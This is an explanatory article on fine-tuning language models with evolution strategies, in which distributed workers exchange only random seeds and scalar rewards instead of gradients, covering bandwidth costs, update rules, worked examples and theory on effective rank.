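# Fine-tuning language models by exchanging only random seeds and rewards

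## Why training together normally needs fast links

Seed-and-scalar exchange lets several computers fine-tune one language model together while sending each other very little data. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a narrower task or goal, such as solving arithmetic puzzles. Computers that share this work usually send each other gradients, which are lists of as many numbers as the model itself contains, so they need the fast links of a data centre. In seed-and-scalar exchange, each computer instead sends a seed, a short number from which the others can rebuild the same random change to the model, and a scalar, a single number that measures how well the changed model did. The method is based on evolution strategies (ES), a family of training algorithms that never compute a gradient.

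### What a training step computes

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called its parameters, and a fixed recipe for combining them with an input text to get an output. A forward pass is one run of the recipe on an input. Training also needs a measure of how good or bad the output was, usually the loss, which Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines as the difference between the prediction and the correct value, added up over a batch of examples. Some tasks use a reward instead, such as 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. A reward with its sign flipped works as a loss, so the mathematics is the same for both.

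The gradient is a list that gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter changes. Backpropagation computes the whole list in a backward pass, using the chain rule to work through the model from output to input. The training program then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, with the learning rate controlling the size of the shift, and moves on to the next batch. For a model with 8 billion parameters, a single backward pass produces 8 billion derivatives, and each step uses all of them.

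Computing the gradient takes extra arithmetic and memory. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard estimate that a forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), and a backward pass about four. Memory is often the tighter limit. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (Malladi, Gao and colleagues, 2023) found that training by backpropagation took up to 12 times as much memory as running the model, because the machine has to keep the intermediate results of the forward pass, the gradient and, with the popular optimizer Adam, a history of past gradients. One 80 GB graphics processor (GPU) could run a model with 30 billion parameters but could train only one with 2.7 billion this way.

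### Averaging gradients over a network

Engineers speed up training by splitting the work. The simplest way is data-parallel training, as described in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025). Every worker (a GPU or a group of them) holds a full copy of the model and computes a gradient on its own share of the data. The workers then average their gradients and all apply the same average, so the copies stay identical. Traditionally they do this after every batch. Without the averaging, each copy would drift towards its own data, and the result would be several mediocre models.

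Machines training together normally need fast links because the gradients they have to average are large. At 2 bytes per number, the gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes, or 128 billion bits. A link of 100 megabits per second needs 1,280 seconds, about 21 minutes, to send it once, and the average still has to be sent back.

How much this slows training depends on the speed of the link. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes training a 10-billion-parameter model on machines spread over three continents. It gives speeds of up to 3.2 terabits per second for data-centre networks and between 500 megabits and 4 gigabits per second for the best connections between the training sites. *ResBM* (2026) puts a typical internet connection at around 1 gigabit per second. These speeds give the following transfer times for the 16 GB gradient.

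| Link | Speed | Time to send 16 GB once |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre network | 3.2 Tbit/s | 0.04 seconds |
| INTELLECT-1 sites, upper end | 4 Gbit/s | 32 seconds |
| Typical internet connection | 1 Gbit/s | 128 seconds |
| INTELLECT-1 sites, lower end | 500 Mbit/s | 256 seconds |
| Slower connection | 100 Mbit/s | 1,280 seconds |

The processors mostly wait while the gradients travel. Kryś and colleagues consider a case where a batch takes 4 seconds to compute. If synchronization takes one second, a fifth of the training time goes to communication. If it takes 60 seconds, a plausible figure for the public internet, the processors do useful work 6.25% of the time. With the 1,280 seconds from the earlier example, the share falls to 0.3%. Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter model with ordinary gradients for 625 steps. A run of that length on the 8-billion-parameter model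 would spend more than nine days sending gradients over the slow link.

Some systems hide part of the delay by sending data while they compute, but slower links also slowed training in tests on much smaller models. *SPICE* (2026) compared its method, in which workers exchange only some of their parameters, with "dense" methods, which exchange all of them, on models of 134 million and 551 million parameters. When the cap on each of the eight GPUs' links was lowered from 10 gigabits per second to 1, every dense method slowed down, while the speed of SPICE hardly changed.

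The 16 GB figure is for full fine-tuning with an exchange at every step, but gradient training can send much less data. LoRA, a common technique, shrinks the gradient by training small added matrices and leaving the original parameters fixed. Malladi and colleagues give 19 million trained parameters for a LoRA fine-tune of a 66-billion-parameter model, or 38 megabytes, which the 100-megabit link would carry in about three seconds. Low-communication gradient methods also cut the traffic between full copies of a model, by a factor of up to 500 according to *ResBM*. A method that sends almost nothing therefore has to beat these approaches as well as full fine-tuning with an exchange at every step.

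### Training by random trials

Evolution strategies date from the 1960s. Salimans, Ho and colleagues applied them to modern neural networks in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017), using simulated robots and video games. The method adds a small random change, called a perturbation, to all the parameters at once, then runs the changed model on a task and records its score. It repeats this many times from the same starting point, with a fresh perturbation each time. It then moves the original parameters towards the perturbations that scored well and away from those that scored badly.

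In symbols, let $\theta$ stand for the parameters and $F(\theta)$ for the reward the model earns with them. Draw $N$ perturbations $\epsilon_1, \dots, \epsilon_N$, each a list as long as $\theta$ whose entries come independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Score each perturbed model to get $R_i = F(\theta + \sigma\epsilon_i)$, where $\sigma$ sets the size of the change. The ES estimate of the gradient and the update are

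$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i\,\epsilon_i, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\hat g,$$

with $\alpha$ as the learning rate. $N$ is the population size. The plus sign is there because a reward should go up; for a loss it becomes a minus.

Multiplying noise by scores and averaging the results approximates a gradient. For small $\sigma$, the score is roughly $F(\theta) + \sigma\,\nabla F(\theta)\cdot\epsilon$, the old score plus a change that depends on the slope in the direction of the perturbation. Multiplying this by $\epsilon/\sigma$ and averaging over many draws removes the first term, because the perturbations average to zero. The second term averages to $\nabla F(\theta)$, because the entries of $\epsilon$ are independent and have variance 1. For larger $\sigma$, the average is the gradient of a blurred objective, the mean reward over a cloud of models around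 $\theta$. This blurring is useful when the reward counts right and wrong answers, because it smooths a count that otherwise moves in jumps and gives backpropagation no slope to follow.

With a finite number of draws, the old score does not cancel exactly, so some noise remains. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models of up to 8 billion parameters with a population of only 30. To reduce the noise, they subtracted the population's mean reward from each $R_i$ and divided by the standard deviation. A perturbation that did worse than average then gets a negative weight and pushes the parameters the other way. They also folded the factor $1/\sigma$ into the learning rate.

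Another way to remove the old score is to try each perturbation in both directions. This two-point estimator scores $\theta + \sigma\epsilon$ and $\theta - \sigma\epsilon$ and uses the difference:

$$\hat g = \frac{F(\theta+\sigma\epsilon) - F(\theta-\sigma\epsilon)}{2\sigma}\,\epsilon.$$

The fraction is a single number, the estimated slope along $\epsilon$. A toy model with two parameters $a$ and $b$ and the reward $2a + b$ has the true gradient $(2, 1)$. The perturbation $(1, -1)$ has slope $2 - 1 = 1$ and gives the estimate $(1, -1)$, which has the correct sign for $a$ but not for $b$. The perturbation $(0.5, 1.5)$ has slope 2.5 and gives $(1.25, 3.75)$. The average of the two estimates, $(1.125, 1.375)$, has the correct sign for both parameters but is still far from accurate. A real model has billions of parameters, and each trial still gives only one slope.

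The two-point form needs two forward passes and no backward pass. Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned mostly on fixed examples with known answers, and found it more efficient than a one-point alternative for the same number of forward passes. Ba and colleagues found no such advantage when the model writes out its reasoning and a checker marks the result. In that setting, the perturbed models generate new answers, so the two scores also differ by chance, and subtracting one from the other no longer reliably cancels the noise.

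*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) points out that evolution strategies (ES) are a form of "zeroth-order optimization", a term for any method that uses only the values of the objective and never its gradient. Ba and colleagues note that ES with paired perturbations is algebraically identical to the two-point zeroth-order estimator, given the same objective, perturbations and scale. The two literatures differ largely in habit. Zeroth-order papers tend to minimize a loss with one or a few perturbations per step, while ES papers tend to maximize a reward with a larger population. Results from either literature are relevant to the other, with some care about the kind of objective.

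### What a seed can replace

An ES perturbation has as many entries as the model has parameters, so sending one would take as long as sending a gradient. But a random number generator produces the perturbation before the model processes any data, whereas a gradient has to be computed from the data. The score therefore contains everything learned from the trial.

Computers usually do this with a pseudorandom generator rather than true randomness. The generator is a calculation that starts from a number, called the seed, and produces a sequence that looks random. A crude one might multiply the seed by 21, add 7, keep the last two digits, then repeat with the result. Starting from 42, it produces 89, 76, 3, 70, 77; starting from 43, it produces 10, 17, 64, 51, 78. Anyone who knows the rule and the seed can reproduce the sequence at any time. Real generators run far longer before repeating and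 have patterns that are much harder to detect. A further calculation turns their output into draws from a normal distribution, and the same seed still gives the same draws.

Ba and colleagues use 32-bit (4-byte) seeds. From the seed and the name of each block of parameters, their program rebuilds a perturbation of the full model. For the 8-billion-parameter example, 4 bytes replace 16 gigabytes. Programs on a single machine already use this method to save memory. Qiu and colleagues add a perturbation to the model layer by layer, score the perturbed model, then reset the random number generator to the same seed and subtract the same numbers, so they never store the whole perturbation.

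Malladi and colleagues extended this idea to store an entire training run. They fine-tuned a 66-billion-parameter model in 20,000 steps, each with one perturbation and one slope. One seed generates the seeds for all the steps, and each slope takes 2 bytes, so the whole record is under 0.1 megabytes. Anyone with the original model can replay the record to reproduce the fine-tuned model, without the training data or any forward passes. Machines could presumably also share such a small record during training, provided they all run the generator identically.

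Small messages are of little use if the resulting training is poor. A gradient indicates how to change every parameter, while a trial yields only one number, so workers may need so many trials that the extra computation cancels out the savings in network traffic. The practical question is whether seeds and rewards are enough for useful fine-tuning on scattered machines with ordinary internet links.

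The amount of data machines exchange also matters to governments and others who want to know who is training what. Kryś and colleagues observe that large training runs have been easy to detect because they sat in single data centres full of tightly connected GPUs. For runs split over several sites, they suggest that monitors might look at how much data a group of machines exchanges and with which addresses. It is unclear what an outside observer could still detect if the exchange shrank from gigabytes to a few bytes per trial.

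## How the exchange works, step by step

Salimans and colleagues' Algorithm 2 combines evolution strategies with shared seeds. Before training begins, every worker loads the same parameters $\theta$, perturbation size $\sigma$ and learning rate $\alpha$. Each worker also has its own seed and the seeds of all the others. The workers then repeat five steps.

1. Each worker generates a perturbation from its own seed.
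2. It adds the perturbation, multiplied by $\sigma$, to its parameters, runs the changed model on the task and records the total reward.
3. It sends the reward to every other worker.
4. It rebuilds the perturbations of all the other workers from their seeds.
5. It computes the ES update given earlier from all the rewards and perturbations, and applies it to its own parameters.

The workers send only rewards over the network, each a single number. They don't need to send parameters because their copies of the model stay identical. Every worker starts a round with the same parameters and has the same rewards and perturbations by the time it computes the update. The update is a fixed calculation on those numbers, so every worker gets the same result, as long as all the machines do the arithmetic identically. The workers then draw new perturbations for the next round.

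In Algorithm 2, each worker tries one perturbation per round, so $N$ is both the number of workers and the population size. A worker could also try several perturbations in a round and send a reward for each.

### One update by hand

Suppose three workers share a model with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and the reward is $-(a^2+b^2)$. The reward is highest, at 0, when both parameters are 0. The workers start at $(1, 2)$, where the reward is $-5$, and use $\sigma = 0.1$. In practice, perturbations come from a normal distribution, but this example uses whole numbers to keep the arithmetic short.

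| Worker | Perturbation | Model it scores | Reward | Reward minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1) | (1.1, 1.9) | −4.82 | −0.0733 |
| 2 | (−1, 0) | (0.9, 2) | −4.81 | −0.0633 |
| 3 | (0, −1) | (1, 1.9) | −4.61 | +0.1367 |

Each worker sends its reward to the other two. All three then compute the mean, −4.7467, and subtract it from every reward, which gives the last column. They use these differences to weight the perturbations:

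$$-0.0733\,(1,-1)\;-\;0.0633\,(-1,0)\;+\;0.1367\,(0,-1)\;\approx\;(-0.010,\,-0.063).$$

The update divides this sum by $N\sigma = 3 \times 0.1 = 0.3$ and multiplies it by the learning rate, which is also 0.3, so the two factors cancel. The parameters move to about $(0.990, 1.937)$, where the reward is −4.73, up from −5.

Worker 1 rebuilt the perturbations of workers 2 and 3, $(-1, 0)$ and $(0, -1)$, from their seeds, so it only had to receive the numbers −4.81 and −4.61. It never ran the models that those workers scored. Each worker shared one scalar, which was enough for all three to reach the same new model. In a model with 8 billion parameters, each perturbation would have 8 billion entries, but the workers would still exchange only three scalars.

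Without subtracting the mean, the weighted sum in this example would be $(-0.01, 9.43)$, and the update would move the parameters to $(0.99, 11.43)$, where the reward is about −132. All three rewards are large negative numbers, so each would push the model strongly away from its perturbation, even though every perturbation improved the reward. Salimans and colleagues published example code that also subtracts the mean, then divides by the standard deviation.

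The three workers' estimate is still poor. It is about $(-0.03, -0.21)$, while the true gradient at $(1, 2)$ is $(-2, -4)$. The estimate has the right signs but is far too short, partly because subtracting the mean gave negative weights to two perturbations that had helped, but less than the third.

If all three models in the example had earned the same reward, every difference from the mean would be zero and the parameters would not change. Salimans and colleagues ran into a version of this problem with Atari games. In some games, the perturbed networks tended to repeat one action whatever was on the screen, so the trials provided little information for updating the parameters. The researchers fixed this for most games with virtual batch normalization, a rescaling inside the network that makes it more sensitive to small changes in the image.

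### Counting the bytes

Suppose 30 workers fine-tune the 8-billion-parameter model and each tries one perturbation per update. If a seed takes 8 bytes and a reward takes 4, each worker's message is 12 bytes and the whole update is 360 bytes. The gradient of the same model is 16 gigabytes, about 44 million times as much. Over a link of 100 megabits per second, the gradient takes about 21 minutes to send and the 360 bytes take about 29 microseconds. Signals between distant sites often take tens of milliseconds to arrive, so when sending the 360 bytes, this delay would matter far more than the amount of data.

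If every worker sends its message directly to the 29 others, the network carries 10,440 bytes per update. Internet protocols also add an address header to each packet, and for an ordinary connection the header is larger than the 12 bytes of content.

The update's exact size in bytes depends on the number formats. With the 4-byte seeds of Ba and colleagues and the 2-byte scalars of Malladi and colleagues, it would shrink to 180 bytes. In every version, the update's size does not depend on the size of the model.

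The workers can also avoid sending seeds by synchronizing them before training, as Salimans and colleagues suggest. Each worker then sends only its reward. For example, each seed could be the round number times 1,000 plus the worker's number. Every worker can then compute every seed for the run, and the update falls to 120 bytes. Workers must send seeds if each picks its own at random. They also need some way to identify a trial when machines join or drop out partway through, because all the remaining workers must omit the same perturbations from the update.

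### The first large runs

To avoid spending time generating new random numbers for every perturbation, Salimans and colleagues had each worker fill a large table with normally distributed noise at the start of training. Each perturbation was a stretch of the table beginning at a random position, which replaces the seed. In a table that starts 0.3, −1.2, 0.8, 0.1, −0.5, a model with three parameters would get (−1.2, 0.8, 0.1) from position 2 and (0.8, 0.1, −0.5) from position 3. These stretches can overlap, so the perturbations are not fully independent, but the team found this caused no problem in practice.

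A noise table suited the small networks that Salimans and colleagues trained; they give about a million parameters as typical for a network that plays such games. For an 8-billion-parameter language model, a single perturbation at 2 bytes per number takes up 16 gigabytes, so the table would have to be larger than the model. The language-model programs described earlier regenerate the noise from a seed instead.

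The team also used the two-point form of ES, which they call mirrored sampling. The second trial needs no new seed, because the other workers can flip the signs of the first perturbation. In the example above, the opposite of worker 1's perturbation leads to $(0.9, 2.1)$ and a reward of −5.22. The difference between the two rewards is 0.4, and dividing it by $2\sigma$ gives 2, which is exactly the true slope in this direction. This calculation doesn't require subtracting a mean.

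The third change was to replace rewards with ranks before computing the update. Rewards of 3, 5 and 400 become 1, 2 and 3, so one extreme reward cannot dominate the update. Every worker already has the full list of rewards, so it can rank them without further messages.

All workers must wait for the slowest trial before they can update. One network may lose a game in seconds while another plays for many minutes. The team therefore capped the length of each game, and they note that a cap of twice the average length keeps the processors busy at least half the time.

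Salimans and colleagues tested how the method scales by training a simulated humanoid robot to walk. Training took about 11 hours on one machine with 18 processor cores, and about 10 minutes on 80 such machines with 1,440 cores in total, which is roughly 66 times faster. They rented the machines from Amazon's cloud and used no special network. They give about 10 hours as a typical time for the gradient-based method A3C on 32 cores, and add that A3C was hard to spread over ordinary cloud machines because it needed so much bandwidth.

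Salimans and colleagues trained on 51 Atari games, using 720 cores for about an hour per game. They compared the final scores with published results for A3C after a day of training. ES did better on 23 games and worse on 28. It needed 3 to 10 times as much data to match A3C on most of the games, but skipping backpropagation saved enough arithmetic that total computation was about the same.

In these runs, over a thousand workers trained one network by exchanging scalars. The runs did not test slow links between distant sites, and the networks were small enough that their gradients would have been quick to send by today's standards. A gradient with a million 4-byte entries takes up 4 megabytes, which a 100-megabit-per-second link carries in about a third of a second.

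Later tests gave less support to ES for learning games. Martínez, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution Strategies for Deep RL pretraining*, found that it did not consistently train faster than gradient-based methods. In Breakout, a gradient-trained network reached a mean reward of about 30, while ES stalled near 1.5 when it learned from the screen. ES had already done badly at Breakout in 2017, scoring 9.5 against 551.6 for A3C. On simulated robots, Martínez and colleagues found ES slower but more consistent across runs. At least in Flappy Bird, they ran the ES trials one after another while the gradient method used several copies of the game in parallel, so that comparison left out the main advantage of ES, which is that its trials can run in parallel.

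### A training log that rebuilds the model

Seeds and rewards contain everything the workers need to compute an update, so a saved list of them is a complete record of the training. The final model after $T$ updates is the starting model plus a long weighted sum of perturbations:

$$\theta_T = \theta_0 + \frac{\alpha}{N\sigma}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(R_{t,i}-\bar R_t\right)\epsilon_{t,i}.$$

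Here $\bar R_t$ is the mean reward in round $t$. The seeds determine the perturbations, and the rewards determine their weights. At 360 bytes per update, 1,000 updates take 360 kilobytes, while a full copy of the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 gigabytes.

Anyone with the log, the starting model, the settings and the update rule can replay the updates to rebuild the fine-tuned model, as with the record that Malladi and colleagues kept of their 66-billion-parameter run. They can also stop after, say, 600 updates to get the model as it stood then. A worker that loses its connection can use the log to catch up without downloading new parameters.

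An outsider who records the whole exchange can also rebuild the fine-tuned model if the starting model is public and the workers send their seeds and rewards unencrypted. If the workers agreed on their seeds privately in advance, the outsider would have only the rewards, which are useless without the perturbations they belong to.

*Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) used a similar record for a genetic algorithm. The algorithm copies a successful network, adds one random perturbation and tests the result, keeping the best performers as parents for the next generation. Each network is therefore its starting point plus a series of perturbations, and the team stored it as a list of 28-bit seeds. The list needs no rewards because each perturbation was added at full strength. Storing networks this way reduced the size of those with more than 4 million parameters by a factor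 of between 8,000 and 50,000.

Such and colleagues note that this method can compress only networks produced by this kind of training. An ES log has the same limit, because a model fine-tuned with ordinary gradients has no such list of seeds.

### The work of rebuilding

Exchanging only seeds and rewards keeps messages small but gives every worker more to compute. To apply one update, a worker must generate $N$ perturbations, each with one entry per parameter, so the work is proportional to the population size times the parameter count. For 30 perturbations of an 8-billion-parameter model, that is 240 billion random numbers per update. Adding machines does not reduce this work, because every worker rebuilds all the perturbations.

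A rough calculation shows when rebuilding becomes a problem. Suppose each worker can generate and add up 100 billion random numbers per second, needs 8 seconds to score a perturbed model, and tries one perturbation per update. With 30 workers, rebuilding takes 2.4 seconds. With 100, it takes 8 seconds, as long as scoring. With 10,000, it takes 800 seconds, or more than 13 minutes, so workers spend most of their computing time on rebuilding. Sending the full gradient once over the 100-megabit link took 21 minutes, so rebuilding with this many workers uses up much of the time saved on the network.

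Replaying a log repeats the same work except for the scoring. At the assumed speed, replaying the 1,000 updates with a population of 30 would take 40 minutes.

In the 2017 runs, rebuilding took a small part of the total time, even with 1,440 workers, because the networks were small and the noise table saved most of the work of generating random numbers. Salimans and colleagues expected rebuilding to take a larger share of the time with much larger networks or many more workers. They suggested that each worker could perturb only some of the parameters, so the others would have fewer numbers to rebuild. In the extreme case, each trial would change a single parameter and measure its effect.

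Such and colleagues say their genetic algorithm is faster than ES partly because it does less of this computation. ES averages over as many as 10,000 perturbations per update, which they describe as slow for large networks, while the genetic algorithm adds one perturbation to each copy. The averaging can still be worthwhile, since on the walking humanoid their algorithm needed about 1,500 generations to pass a score that ES passed in about 100. The problem also arises with language models. *SeedFlood* (2026), a method for fine-tuning them without a central server, treats the growing computation on each worker as one of three obstacles to overcome.

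### From sharing work to saving memory

Malladi and colleagues brought seed regeneration to language models in 2023 with MeZO, short for memory-efficient zeroth-order optimizer. They wanted to fine-tune a large model with no more memory than it takes to run it, so MeZO regenerates each perturbation from its seed instead of storing it. The program of Qiu and colleagues later did the same.

Each step uses the two-point estimator and resets the random number generator to the same seed four times. After the first reset, the program adds the perturbation to the parameters and measures the loss on a batch of examples. After the second, it subtracts twice the perturbation and measures the loss again. After the third, it adds the perturbation back, which restores the original parameters. After the fourth, it uses the same random numbers to update the parameters.

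In the earlier example, the loss would be $a^2+b^2$, starting at 5. With the perturbation $(1, -1)$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, MeZO measures losses of 4.82 at $(1.1, 1.9)$ and 5.22 at $(0.9, 2.1)$, so the slope is −2. A learning rate of 0.1 then moves the parameters from $(1, 2)$ to $(1.2, 1.8)$, and the loss falls to 4.68. The step moved $a$ in the wrong direction, but the change in $b$ lowered the loss by more than the change in $a$ raised it.

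A MeZO step needs no network, but it produces the two numbers that workers would exchange, a seed and a scalar slope. Princeton NLP's *MeZO* project page notes that the program can rebuild the update from any past step using only these two numbers. In a distributed version, each machine would test its own perturbation and send the seed and slope to the others, which would rebuild the perturbation as in Algorithm 2.

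It was far from obvious that this would work for language models. Salimans and colleagues warned in 2017 that ES was competitive only where training has to estimate the gradient from trial runs anyway, as in games. In their test on recognizing handwritten digits, where backpropagation gives the exact gradient, ES was up to 1,000 times slower. MeZO mostly trains on tasks like digit recognition, with fixed examples and known answers.

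Dang, Guo and colleagues write in *FZOO* that methods like MeZO usually need tens of times more steps to converge. But Princeton NLP reports that, on a 30-billion-parameter model, a MeZO step was more than 7 times faster than a step of standard fine-tuning, and the whole run took half as many GPU-hours.

The extra steps add little network traffic. If 30 workers each sent a 12-byte message at each of 20,000 steps, the messages would total 7.2 megabytes, less than a thousandth the size of a single 16-gigabyte gradient. The workers would still have to run the model for every trial, rebuild every perturbation and wait for one another at every step.

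## What theory says one scalar can teach a large model

A few dozen scalars give the slope of the loss along a few dozen random directions, while a model with 7 billion parameters has 7 billion independent directions. Training can still succeed, but only if the loss has a favourable shape.

### The error in the estimate

The error is easiest to calculate for the two-point estimator with perturbations whose entries are +1 or −1, each with probability one half. Call such a perturbation $z$, the true gradient $g$ and the number of parameters $d$. For a small perturbation size, the scalar is the slope $z\cdot g$, and one direction gives the estimate $(z\cdot g)\,z$. Since $z_j^2 = 1$, the entry for parameter $j$ is

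$$(z\cdot g)\,z_j = g_j + z_j\sum_{k\neq j} z_k g_k.$$

The first term is the correct slope for parameter $j$. The second mixes in the slopes of all the other parameters with random signs. It averages to zero, but its square averages to the sum of $g_k^2$ over the other parameters. Each $g_k^2$ appears in the errors of $d-1$ parameters, so the total squared error averages $(d-1)\|g\|^2$. Averaging $n$ independent directions divides this by $n$:

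$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g - g\|^2}{\|g\|^2} = \frac{d-1}{n}.$$

Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026) give this proof in *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining Through Model Sharding* for a smooth loss on a fixed batch of examples. They leave out a correction that vanishes as the perturbations shrink. If the perturbations are normally distributed, $d-1$ becomes $d+1$.

The formula holds in the earlier toy model, where the gradient is $(2, 1)$. The direction $(1, 1)$ has slope 3 and gives the estimate $(3, 3)$, which is off by $(1, 2)$. The direction $(1, -1)$ has slope 1 and gives $(1, -1)$, which is off by $(-1, -2)$. Both squared errors are 5, equal to the squared length of the gradient, so their ratio to it is 1, which matches $(d-1)/n$ with $d = 2$ and $n = 1$.

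The formula also gives the alignment between the estimate and the true gradient, meaning the cosine of the angle between them. A value of 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. On average, the estimate contains the whole true gradient, but the error makes it about $\sqrt{1+(d-1)/n}$ times as long. The alignment is therefore about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(d-1)/n}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{n}{d}} \quad\text{when } n \text{ is much smaller than } d.$$

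For 30 directions and 7 billion parameters, the cosine is 0.000065, which corresponds to an angle of about 89.996 degrees. The error is about 15,000 times as long as the gradient. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) obtain the same ratio for the one-point form with normalized rewards that Qiu and colleagues used.

Using enough workers to make the estimate accurate would eliminate the bandwidth savings, which depend on using a very poor estimate. To reduce the error to the length of the gradient, the workers would need about 7 billion directions per update. At 4 bytes each, the scalars would take up 28 gigabytes, twice the size of a gradient with 2 bytes per entry.

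### Why this should make training slow

A poor estimate can still improve the model if the steps are small enough. Suppose the loss curves upwards equally in every direction, with curvature $\ell$. After a step with learning rate $\alpha$, the loss falls on average by at least

$$\alpha\|g\|^2 - \frac{\alpha^2\ell}{2}\left(1+\frac{d-1}{n}\right)\|g\|^2.$$

The first term is the progress along the gradient. The second is the penalty for moving, and nearly all of the movement is in useless directions. To limit this penalty, the learning rate has to be $1+(d-1)/n$ times smaller than with an exact gradient, so training takes that many times more steps. With $n = 30$ directions and $d = 7$ billion parameters, the factor is about 233 million.

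Yurii Nesterov and Vladimir Spokoiny reached a similar conclusion in 2011. Salimans and colleagues summarize it as saying that the number of steps grows in proportion to the dimension for general non-smooth problems. Adding directions to keep the error constant takes no less computation. Chaubard and colleagues point out that a model ten times larger then needs ten times as many directions, each with a forward pass that takes ten times as much computation, so the computation per step grows a hundredfold. *Hyper-ES* (2026) also concludes from its mathematics that ES applied directly to a language model becomes "ineffective and unstable".

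These predictions are far too pessimistic for at least some fine-tuning. By the formula above, MeZO with one direction per step would need about 8 trillion steps to match the 625 gradient steps that Malladi and colleagues used on their 13-billion-parameter model. MeZO ran for 20,000 steps and came close to ordinary fine-tuning on most of the tasks.

### Counting only the directions that curve

Salimans and colleagues gave a simple example of how the parameter count can be a misleading measure of difficulty. If a linear model is given every feature twice, with a separate weight for each copy, it has twice as many parameters. But only the sum of each pair of weights affects the prediction, so the problem is no harder. ES makes the same progress on both versions once the noise and the learning rate are reduced. Salimans and colleagues halve both, but the noise should be divided by $\sqrt{2}$,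 because two independent perturbations of size $\sigma/\sqrt{2}$ add up to one of size $\sigma$.

The same idea changes the estimate of how slow training will be. Let $\ell$ now be the largest curvature in any direction, and let the effective rank $r$ be the sum of the curvatures in all directions divided by $\ell$. With normal perturbations and no downward curvature, the cost of a step is at most

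$$\frac{\alpha^2\ell}{2}\left(1+\frac{r+1}{n}\right)\|g\|^2.$$

The parameter count no longer appears in the formula. Noise in a flat direction doesn't change the loss, so only the total curvature matters. The table shows how many times more steps than with an exact gradient the formula predicts for 7 billion parameters and 30 directions.

| Curvature | Effective rank | Increase in steps |
|---|---|---|
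| 1 in every direction | 7 billion | 233 million times |
| 1 in 100 directions, 0 in the rest | 100 | 4.4 times |
| 1 in 100 directions, one millionth in the rest | 7,100 | 238 times |

Even a tiny curvature adds up over billions of directions, as the last row shows, so the slowdown is mild only if the flat directions are very flat.

Malladi and colleagues' theory of MeZO assumes that adequate pre-training leaves the loss with a low effective rank near the current parameters. Under this assumption, their Theorem 1 shows that progress per step depends on the effective rank rather than the number of parameters. Lemma 3 extends the result to the convergence of a whole run.

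Their experiments fit this theory. On a 350-million-parameter model, MeZO converged at similar rates whether it trained all the parameters, LoRA matrices or a short learned prefix, although these differ enormously in size. It also worked only when a prompt made the task resemble the model's pre-training text. The step counts above, 20,000 and 625, differ by a factor of 32, which gives a very rough estimate of $r = 30$ for the effective rank, with one direction per step. But the team set both step counts in advance, and the ordinary runs used Adam, which the formula doesn't cover.

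### Evidence from language models

Other work suggests that fine-tuning depends on only a few directions. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) cites studies in which training succeeded within a small random subspace of the parameters, and one in which a model learned mathematical reasoning tasks by changing only 13 parameters. These studies show that a good solution exists nearby in a few dimensions, but ES also needs noise in the other dimensions to be harmless, which they don't show.

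Liang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, propose that only a small number of directions have appreciable curvature, and that this number does not grow in proportion to model size. Extra parameters would then mostly add flat directions. To test this, they drew 240 random perturbations for each of four models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They measured how much each perturbation changed the reward on three sets of questions, then calculated the expected improvement from the best of $N$ perturbations. The gains levelled off at about 30 to 40 perturbations for every model, so larger models did not need larger samples.

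As Liang and colleagues note, taking the best of a growing sample gives diminishing returns in general, so the levelling off is not evidence for their hypothesis. The lack of any shift with model size is better but still indirect evidence. On a slope with no curvature, half of all random perturbations improve the reward, however many parameters the model has. The test therefore shows that the total curvature was small compared with the slope at that perturbation size, but not how many directions share the curvature.

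They also studied runs in which the reward rose, peaked and then fell. A toy model with 128 parameters, 16 of them strongly curved, reproduced this pattern. Training quickly used up the gains in the strongly curved directions, while noise kept building up in the others. A larger population reduced the later decline in reward.

Dailey and colleagues found that ES can improve a model even when every perturbed copy scores worse than the original. This happened for much of the training when they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on small Sudoku puzzles and on Countdown, an arithmetic game, with 30 perturbations per update. The result contradicts the view of Liang and colleagues that small populations work because they reliably include improvements.

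Their explanation relies on the geometry of high-dimensional space. Perturbations with billions of entries all have almost exactly the same length, so curvature lowers their rewards by similar amounts. Subtracting the mean reward removes this common loss and leaves the differences due to the slope. The average gain from an update is then roughly

$$\frac{\alpha\,\sigma\,\|g\|^2}{s} - \frac{\alpha^2}{2N}\,\mathrm{tr}(Q),$$

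where $s$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, $N$ is the population size and $\mathrm{tr}(Q)$ is the sum of the downward curvatures of the reward. As in the effective-rank argument, the cost of the noise depends on the total curvature, and a larger population reduces it.

Their model also suggests that the curvature involves more than a handful of directions. Late in training on Sudoku, the perturbed models scored several standard deviations below the original. According to their equations, a gap of $k$ standard deviations requires the participation ratio, a related measure of effective rank, to be at least $2k^2$. A gap of 5 would mean a ratio of at least 50, and the true value could be far higher.

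In these runs, the parameters move much farther at random than along the gradient. Dailey and colleagues report that Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) found in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* that the parameters drifted almost exactly like a random walk, with a squared distance of $\alpha^2 T d/N$ after $T$ updates. For the Sudoku run (500 updates and $\alpha = 0.0005$), this gives a distance of about 171, while the expected movement along the gradient totals at most 0.25. The model still improved, so drifting in most of those directions must have had little effect on the reward.

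### How large the perturbations can be

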